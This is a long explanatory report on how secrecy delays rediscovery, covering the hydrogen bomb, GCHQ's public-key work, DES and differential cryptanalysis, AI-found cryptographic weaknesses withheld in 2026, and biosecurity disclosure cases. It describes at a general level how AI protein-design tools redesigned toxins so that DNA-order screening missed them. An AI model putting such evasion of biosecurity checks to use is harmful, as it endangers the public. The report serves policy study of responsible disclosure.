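In August 1945, days after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States itself published the Smyth report, an official outline of the Manhattan Project that discussed plutonium in some detail. Tate used it to judge whether the withheld papers were safe to print. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes physicists who submitted a book on the subject in 1946 and insisted that any physicist could have worked out the book's contents from the Smyth report and the recent open literature.

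That probably mattered less than it sounds. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of its construction and manufacturing. He also argued that the country couldn't keep scientific knowledge from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists. The bombings had already shown every government that an atomic bomb was possible.

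### Two routes to the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how long secrecy can delay an independent discovery, though spies complicate this case too. It gets part of its energy from fusing light nuclei, and early American plans for one didn't work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in the spring of 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb of its own design in August 1953. David Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Soviet scientists reached their version of the Teller–Ulam idea in early 1954. The Nuclear Museum dates their first megaton-range test to November 22, 1955. The American lead was therefore about three years for both the idea and the test.

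Fuchs had passed early American plans to Moscow, and American physicists disagreed about how much the plans had helped Soviet scientists. Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that every important point in them had been wrong, so they would have led to the same failure. Teller replied that the plans could have led to the successful idea. Russian records support Bethe on the main point. Holloway reports that Soviet scientists worked on a version of the failed American design until early 1954.

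The stolen plans did, however, first get the Soviet authorities interested in the hydrogen bomb. They also included an idea that later proved central, although neither side understood its importance before 1951. Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concludes that espionage aided the early Soviet work but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that the 1953 bomb was a crucial step towards the later design, even though American experts had dismissed it as a dead end.

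American successes also showed what was possible. President Truman publicly ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and Holloway finds that this decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. Without them, the Soviet Union might have taken longer than three years.

It's hard to say who made the Soviet discovery. One of the scientists recalled rumours that credited Yakov Zeldovich, Andrei Sakharov, both or somebody else. The discovery may also not have been independent. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim in a book that a spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory gave Moscow the secret, but historians consider their case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). If Reed and Stillman are right, the three years show how long it took to steal and use the idea, and independent discovery might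 have taken much longer.

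## What happened when secret and open cryptographers found the same things?

Outsiders rediscovered what government cryptographers had kept secret, about three to 16 years later. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption first but did little with it. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew a powerful code-breaking method long before anyone published it. They used it to strengthen an American cipher while designers elsewhere built ciphers that the method could break. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not say what the weaknesses were.

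### Public-key encryption

Older ciphers use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people must share a key before they can write to each other privately. Public-key encryption uses two related keys. The recipient publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, which decrypts it. In the best-known version, RSA, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers that only the recipient knows. A toy version uses 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient uses the primes to work out the decryption exponent, 7, then raises 31 to that power, takes the remainder again and gets 4. Anyone can factor 33, but when RSA appeared, nobody could come close to factoring the product of two very large primes.

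In 1969, James Ellis of GCHQ had the idea that a sender could encrypt a message without knowing any secret. He had read a wartime report from the Bell telephone company about protecting calls by having the receiver add noise to the line and then subtract it. His internal report of January 1970 showed that encryption could work this way in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in autumn 1973 and solved it, by his own account, in about half an hour. His solution was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson, a friend and colleague, looked for a flaw in it and instead found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap.

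In a course at Berkeley in autumn 1974, a student named Ralph Merkle proposed a weaker solution to the same problem. His teacher was unimpressed, and a journal rejected his first version. At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a practical key exchange in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up RSA in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978.

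| Result | GCHQ report | Open report | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

These gaps somewhat overstate how far behind the outsiders were, because people have ideas before they publish them. Merkle was less than five years behind Ellis. Williamson didn't write up the simpler version of his key exchange, the one that matches Diffie and Hellman's, until August 1976. He had no proof that it was secure and had begun to doubt the whole approach.

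Secrecy seems to have slowed GCHQ's own work. Cocks's method came almost four years after Ellis's idea, although Cocks needed only half an hour once somebody told him about the problem. Outside GCHQ, the MIT team read Diffie and Hellman's paper and had a method within about five months. The published idea signalled that a method was feasible and reached people with the right background whom Diffie and Hellman would not have known to ask.

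GCHQ shared its discovery with the NSA, but the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. The papers GCHQ has released don't show that it used the method before 1976 or that it thought of digital signatures, which use the private key to prove who wrote a message. Diffie and Hellman described signatures in their first paper. GCHQ made its work public only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the MIT team had patented RSA and founded a company to sell it.

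Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, claimed that his agency had known about public-key encryption even earlier, in the 1960s. The NSA has never released a document that proves it. GCHQ's claim is much stronger because historians can read its dated reports.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, is a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, and that the US government adopted in 1977. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained how IBM had chosen the S-boxes, eight small tables that do much of the scrambling, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

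In 1990 Shamir and his student Eli Biham, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking such ciphers. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in particular bits, gets the target to encrypt both with the same unknown key, and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. If one starting difference leads to a particular later difference unusually often, the attacker can use many such pairs to narrow down the key.

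Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their method, differential cryptanalysis, surprisingly well, and that small changes to the S-boxes usually made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that the IBM team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM staff later said that the NSA already knew the method, so at least three groups found it.

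Each S-box turns six bits into four. Any given difference between two inputs can come from 32 pairs, and IBM required that no more than eight of them give the same output difference. An input difference therefore produces any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. Other rules ensured that a difference could cancel out within a round of scrambling only if it involved at least three S-boxes.

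The effect compounds over DES's 16 rounds. The best pattern Biham and Shamir found holds over two rounds with a probability of about 1/234, and their attack on the full cipher requires it to hold six times in a row. The attacker therefore needs on the order of $234^6$, or 160 trillion, pairs of messages. If carelessly designed S-boxes had raised the probability to 1/50, about 16 billion pairs would have been enough, roughly 10,000 times fewer.

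Designers who didn't know about the method had no reason to follow these rules. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL as a faster alternative to DES. Biham and Shamir broke its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages. They needed about 1,500 to break Khafre, a cipher by Ralph Merkle, who had worked on public-key encryption.

Coppersmith wrote that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design rules would have revealed the method and weakened America's advantage over other countries. The method stayed secret for about 16 years. During that time, DES users were protected against it without being told why, and users of other ciphers had neither the protection nor the explanation. The secrecy also made a well-designed cipher harder to trust, because it fed the suspicion that DES had a back door.

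In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which works better against DES than Biham and Shamir's method. IBM had not optimised the S-boxes against it, which suggests that neither IBM nor the NSA knew about it in 1974.

### The NSA's attempts to control open research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the publisher of Diffie and Hellman's paper, an engineering society, that discussing cryptography with foreigners might violate arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. That October, on the advice of his university's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference himself so that the students would not risk prosecution.

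The government had a stronger tool in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it bar a patent applicant from disclosing an invention. In spring 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler. Both went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's later that year.

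Inman then tried persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which brought academics and the agency together. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

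Authors had submitted roughly 200 papers under the scheme by the late 1980s, and the NSA objected to only a handful. Few papers may have worried the agency, or researchers may not have submitted the most worrying ones. The scheme also had no power over researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir. In 1987, the government put a secrecy order on an American patent application by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, but they had already presented the work at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order.

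A single reader could easily defeat the review, as happened with Merkle's paper on the Khafre cipher. Merkle's employer, Xerox, sent the paper to the NSA in 1989, and the agency asked it not to publish. Xerox complied, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir broke the cipher soon afterwards. If the NSA had suppressed the paper, outsiders would not have learned that Khafre was weak.

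### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in their joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't repair them. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those newer systems were designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

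The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards on their models, including internal ones, to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on common cryptography. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules, and to move critical systems sooner.

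The public had already heard part of this on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on a separate subject, lattice cryptography, and many people confused the two.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 16 | Anthropic shares draft papers with outside cryptographers | Lattices |
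| November 25 | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says AI companies are almost certainly holding back major results | Speculation |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes the papers, and outside cryptographers publish their assessment | Lattices |
| December 2 | The NSA and two other US agencies call for faster upgrades | Withheld weaknesses |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement | Withheld weaknesses |

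### The government's response

The NSA addressed its advice to the owners of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency urges them to find out where they use vulnerable cryptography, buy equipment that supports the new standards, and make sure they can replace algorithms again later. Some of the work involves new hardware, because the components that check a device's basic software may be impossible to update after purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the agency wants owners to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately.

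A second statement came jointly from the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the affected systems or set a timetable, but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities.

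Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies backed the call the same day. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

This response is much broader than the one in 1974, when IBM and the NSA hardened DES and told nobody else. Organisations can act on the warning without knowing the weakness because a replacement already exists. Without a replacement, telling people that their encryption was weak would mostly have helped attackers decide where to look.

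The replacement will take years, though. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the federal deadlines from a White House memo of June 2026. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems set up encryption keys. By the end of 2031, they must also change how those systems sign data. Most other systems have until 2035.

Even a quick upgrade can't protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Each month that a weakness stayed secret therefore added to the messages that a later attack could expose, which is a good reason to disclose that a weakness exists before every system is ready. It doesn't justify publishing the method, which would let more people read what they had collected.

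### The lattice papers

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them more efficient. One of Anthropic's four papers described a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased Claude model, for some of the related problems. It is faster than earlier methods when the keys are extremely long, but far slower for keys of the length people use.

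To see how both can be true, suppose an old method takes $2^{n/10}$ steps for a problem of size $n$, and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$. At size 500, the old method needs about $2^{50}$ steps and the new one about $2^{80}$, roughly a billion times as many. At size 4,000, the old method needs $2^{400}$ steps and the new one only about $2^{143}$. A mathematician would call the new method a major advance, even though nobody would use it on a problem of size 500.

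The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the papers before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm falls far short of breaking the standards and recommended continuing the move to them. The group thought researchers would probably improve the algorithm soon but was unsure whether the improvements would matter in practice. It therefore advised people to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic said it had become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, though its other three papers had made it more confident in unstructured ones.

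Anthropic had also published earlier attacks. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found that HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. The company seems to publish attacks that are impractical or affect systems not yet in wide use, and to withhold those that affect systems people depend on. This is sensible, but outsiders can see only the attacks the company publishes.

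### Should the research continue?

The NSA apparently wanted tighter control of the research itself. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, cites The New York Times as saying the NSA asked both companies to suspend the research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a Financial Times account of a milder request, to limit the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The milder request would be fairly close to what the companies say they do.

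The companies answered with an argument from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. In their summary, she argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies added that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

The earlier cases support Goldwasser's premise, since outsiders rediscovered both public-key encryption and differential cryptanalysis. But an adversary who rediscovers a secret in 16 years is much less dangerous than one who does so in three. If rivals find the withheld weaknesses at a constant rate, with an average wait of 3.4 years (the length of GCHQ's lead on RSA), the chance that somebody finds them by the end of 2030 is about 70%. The chance is 23% if the average wait is 16 years and 98% if it is one year.

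One year may be the best guess of the three, because two companies have already used AI models to find weaknesses within months of each other, and more companies will have such models soon. But each historical figure comes from a single case, and GCHQ's rivals had no AI.

Goldwasser's argument is also about doing research, not publishing it. A company can accept the argument and still keep every result secret, as the NSA did for decades. The research becomes useful to the public when somebody warns defenders, as the companies did in this case.

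### Criticism of the secrecy

Most of the criticism concerns the lattice papers, which Anthropic kept confidential for two weeks while outsiders read them. Rumours about broken encryption spread before the release, and cryptocurrency holders were especially worried. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an early copy, publicly reassured them that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they work today. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he then asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him.

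The mathematician Elliot Glazer went further and called the delay a failed attempt at responsible disclosure that had caused unnecessary panic. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* and replies that people were wrong to assume nothing serious was happening just because this result was harmless. In *How to Respond*, Knodel (2026) mostly blames the commentators, who she thinks should have waited for the papers.

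Kobeissi has the stronger argument about communication. Anthropic could have said during those two weeks that it had found no practical attack on the standards, without helping rivals much. His complaint doesn't show that two weeks of outside review were a mistake, because the reviewers' assessment calmed people afterwards.

The government's vagueness also caused confusion. MeriTalk and The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* both linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers. The companies did not say until December 5 that the government had been referring to different discoveries. For three days, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the new standards were the problem, when the government wanted people to adopt them faster.

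CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This request could apply to both sets of findings. Failed attacks are valuable evidence that a system is secure, and publishing them would usually help attackers much less than publishing successful ones.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the lattice results, because Anthropic published the papers and proofs, but they have to rely on witnesses for the withheld weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, said the discovery was new and valid. The NSA and Prince also confirm that the companies told them about something serious. These statements make it very unlikely that the companies invented the weaknesses, but they are probably all based on the same disclosures, which makes them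 weaker evidence than separate investigations would be.

The companies' migration is better evidence than their statements, because moving large systems several years early is expensive. Such moves can also give clues about which systems are weak. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. This doesn't show that P-256 is one of the weak systems, because the post-quantum transition will replace it anyway.

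Several important facts remain unknown:

- which systems are weak, and how expensive an attack would be;
- whether the two companies found the same weaknesses or different ones;
- when each company made its discovery, and how soon it told the government;
- whether anyone else has found them.

Whether the companies found the same weaknesses matters most for parallel discovery. They said only that they had "separately found weaknesses", which would be true even if the two sets did not overlap. If the weaknesses are different, the case shows that AI models are getting good at this kind of work, but not that someone else soon discovers a withheld result.

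Some kinds of result would be easier to check than others. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to judge, and even a computer-checked proof depends on someone having stated the theorem correctly. A company could prove that it had a complete attack without revealing the method, by breaking a test key that outsiders had chosen, but this would also reveal which system was weak.

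Dates are easier to preserve safely. The companies could publish a cryptographic hash of their dated records now and release the records later, as Anthropic did with its software flaws. They would need to add a long random string, called a salt, before computing the hash, because people can guess predictable text and check their guesses against an unsalted hash. On November 29, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted an unsalted hash of the title of one lattice paper, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning. The joint statement mentions no such record of the discovery dates.

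## How has biology handled results that could be misused?

Biologists have tried withholding dangerous details from papers, with mixed results. Redacting the details failed for two bird flu papers in 2012 because nobody had a way to share them with the people who needed them. The details of a botulinum toxin reported in 2013 stayed redacted for about a year, but this also made it harder to discover that an existing treatment worked. A Microsoft-led team did better in 2025. It first told the companies that could fix the problem, then published most of its results and had an outside organisation vet requests for the rest.

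| Case | Who decided | What they withheld | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | US officials and their advisers, the authors, two journals and the Dutch government | Both papers, while officials debated redaction | Four to six months after the request | Full publication and new US rules |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The authors, after talks with the government | The gene sequence | About a year | Other scientists found that an existing antitoxin worked |
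| Horsepox, 2017–2018 | The authors and a journal's committee | Nothing | Not applicable | A dispute over whether the paper made smallpox easier to recreate |
| AI protein design, 2023–2025 | The authors, after consulting officials and companies | The whole finding, then some data and code | Over a year for the finding; no fixed end for the rest | Better screening of DNA orders |

### Two bird flu papers

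H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted separate papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads between people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread this way among mammals.

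The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or specific mutations, according to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Its members called this an unprecedented recommendation in the life sciences. The government passed the recommendation on in December 2011, but it was not binding.

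The plan would have disclosed that a pandemic strain was possible but withheld the method for making it. The board wanted health officials to know that such a strain could arise in nature, but it did not want to help anyone make one.

*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the H5N1 papers, provided that the government found a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. No such system existed. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the problem. Setting up a system would have meant working out who could see the details, who would judge requests, how to send the information securely and whether it would stay secret afterwards. The system also had to comply with many countries' laws and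 work quickly, because laboratories tracking H5N1 could use the list of mutations to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The participants concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers.

They also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret, since both groups had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This objection is more serious because building a distribution system wouldn't resolve it. But redaction might still have stopped less skilled people. Some participants were also directly involved in the research and had an interest in publishing it.

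The two groups had found different sets of mutations with a similar effect, so redacting only one paper would have achieved little. This was parallel discovery, but the groups shared a funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and both used well-known techniques. The board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments.

### The board's reversal

The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Members had also seen unpublished data about the virus in the wild and received a classified briefing.

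The majority and minority disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's virus was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority thought the mutations he described did not produce such a virus. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could soon help someone misuse the research. The majority also expected the data to improve surveillance of flu viruses. The minority replied that existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and that watching for these mutations might distract people from more important ones.

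The board also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could make them less willing to cooperate. Countries where H5N1 circulates had supplied virus samples for research and expected to share in the benefits.

Outsiders could hardly follow this argument without the papers. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, the press and public believed for months that the airborne viruses were as deadly as the wild ones, and nobody corrected this until March. Fouchier said he had not felt able to discuss the details while the paper was under review. Withholding the papers may therefore have made the research look more dangerous than most of the board eventually thought it was.

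The US government accepted the board's advice in April, but Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export under European dual-use rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic research, but he applied for a licence under protest and received it later that month. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that Fouchier had needed the licence. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had, so it remained unclear whether a government could use export law to stop a scientific paper.

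On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers also announced a 60-day moratorium on their research that made H5N1 more transmissible, but it lasted about a year. Unlike redaction, the moratorium prevented new results of this kind, at least in the laboratories that joined it.

The board urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive results before the next such paper arrived. Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that the board's recommendations had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre.

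In March 2012, the government introduced a policy for reviewing risky research before and during the work, when it is easier to change than a finished paper. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes the biologist Richard Ebright, who called the policy "a tremendous step forward" but considered its lack of independent oversight a serious weakness.

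### The botulinum toxin that seemed untreatable

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They found it in a sample from a child with botulism. In tests on mice, none of the seven antitoxins available from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) neutralised it, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

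Researchers published two papers on a novel botulinum toxin but withheld its gene sequence until somebody could develop an antidote. Grant calls this a publishing first in *Secret Botulism Paper Published*. The researchers had talked to the government, but Korch (2014) explained in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that withholding the sequence was not an official recommendation or a condition of publication. David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, told Scientific American that the researchers "did the right thing". He also hoped such cases would be rare.

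KRCU (2014) reports that other scientists couldn't check whether the toxin was new or as dangerous as it seemed. When they finally obtained the bacterial strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. A later study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found it less of a threat than first reported, according to CIDRAP. The existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it. One scientist said this had made releasing the sequence less risky, according to ScienceBlog's copy of the CIDRAP report.

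The researchers had good reason to be cautious, because their tests suggested that no treatment existed. They planned to withhold the sequence until an antidote was available. One already was, but other scientists needed the strain or the sequence to discover this. The study that corrected the mistake compared the toxin's sequence with those of known types, which readers of the 2013 papers could not do.

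A confidential check by a second laboratory before publication might have caught the error without making the sequence public. Anthropic later arranged a similar check, giving outside cryptographers two weeks to examine its lattice papers.

### Horsepox and the argument that nothing was new

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to the smallpox virus, which health workers had eradicated outside laboratories by 1980. The biotech company Tonix Pharmaceuticals funded the project, hoping to make a better smallpox vaccine. News of the result came out in 2017, and *PLOS One* published the paper on January 19, 2018.

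A dual-use research committee at PLOS, the journal's publisher, approved the paper, according to CUSJC's *“Do-it-yourself” Smallpox study renews debate on ethical concerns in scientific research*. One member, Grant McFadden, had published papers with Evans. This made the committee look less independent, though expert reviewers without such connections are hard to find in a small field.

Before horsepox, nobody had synthesised a virus from its family, and the same techniques would apply directly to smallpox, according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). Inglesby argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that the horsepox paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* reports that critics objected to the paper as a manual for recreating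 this kind of virus. Evans defended it by saying, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field."

Evans and his critics could both be right, because a paper can contain only familiar steps and still save people time by combining them and showing that they work. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, themselves say the work shows that "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". That claim about feasibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work revealed nothing important.

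But people had been discussing the result since 2017, so they already knew it was feasible when the paper appeared. The journal could still have limited how much the paper reduced the effort of repeating the work. Nobody seems to have measured that reduction. It was probably small for an experienced virologist and larger for someone with less training, though even a detailed paper doesn't replace practical skill.

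The 2012 US policy could not have stopped the horsepox project because it didn't apply to research that was privately funded or done abroad. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, adds that horsepox wasn't on the policy's list of covered agents. As with the French physicists in 1939, one group could have gone ahead whatever the others did. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

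In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Perhaps people had concluded that a second demonstration added little to the first. Work that had alarmed experts two years earlier may also have become normal.

### AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders

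Many companies that make DNA to order check orders for parts of dangerous organisms or toxins. Their software has mostly looked for similarity to known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Computer predictions suggested some of the new versions might still work. When the researchers tested the screening at four companies, almost all the redesigned sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025). A White House biosecurity official who read their first paper advised them not to distribute it.

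The team followed the software practice of coordinated disclosure. Its members describe the process in a Microsoft Research podcast:

- In October 2023 they found the flaw, and within about two weeks the major screening tools had a repair for the first toxin.
- Over the following months they tested redesigned versions of 72 proteins and improved the repair.
- Around July 2024 they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in 10 countries.
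- In December 2024 they posted a preprint, a draft paper that had not yet gone through peer review, with many details left out.
- On October 2, 2025, *Science* published the full study.

The first repair took much less time than the debate about what to print, which Wittmann said took the team between a year and a half and nearly two years. Confidentiality was still useful after the first repair, because a repair that catches one toxin may miss others. But the companies had the improved tools by July 2024, so the delay after that was mainly due to concern about how much the paper itself might help attackers.

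Some of the experts the team consulted wanted it to share nothing because an engineered pandemic could be so destructive, while others argued that nobody could build defences without the information. The preprint left out more than the final paper. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said some protein designers found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data. Withholding evidence can therefore make a real risk easier to dismiss.

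### What the repair left undone

The improved tools still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that the team considered most likely to work. The team based that judgment on computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so the figure doesn't show how many of the missed ones would be harmful.

The 3% also applies only to the AI tools of 2023. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, wants researchers to repeat the study every six months because design tools keep improving. Most of the tools in the study produced variations on known proteins. A more capable tool might design a protein that resembles nothing in the databases, so the repaired software would have little to compare it with.

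*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a protein is likely to do, whether or not it resembles a known danger. It suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to more complex functions. This would take more than updating existing software, because scientists still can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein does.

### Tiered access to the data

When the team submitted its paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld. Redaction had failed over the same problem in 2012, but this time the team created a way to share the details. It divided the sensitive material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences together with the screening results, and the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit launched in 2024, controls access to all three.

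Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the procedure. A researcher gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release the material publicly if the danger declines, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely. Alexanian added that rejected applicants receive the reasons and can respond.

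The team decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would help an attacker who already had the public tools. A skilled person could use those tools to reproduce much of the work, so the tiers mainly keep a finished version from people who would struggle to build their own.

Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to endorse such a tiered-access system. The system has a designated organisation, criteria and funding, which participants at the WHO meeting couldn't settle. But IBBIS has an easier task, because it mostly has to serve researchers who want to reproduce or extend one study. In 2012 health laboratories around the world needed the flu data quickly, so tiered access might have failed in the H5N1 case even with these arrangements.

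### Wider use of managed access

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would extend this approach from one study's data to AI tools in general. Developers would match restrictions to each tool's risk and keep low-risk tools easy to obtain. A separate proposal would sort pathogen data into five levels and keep developers from freely training models on the most dangerous kinds.

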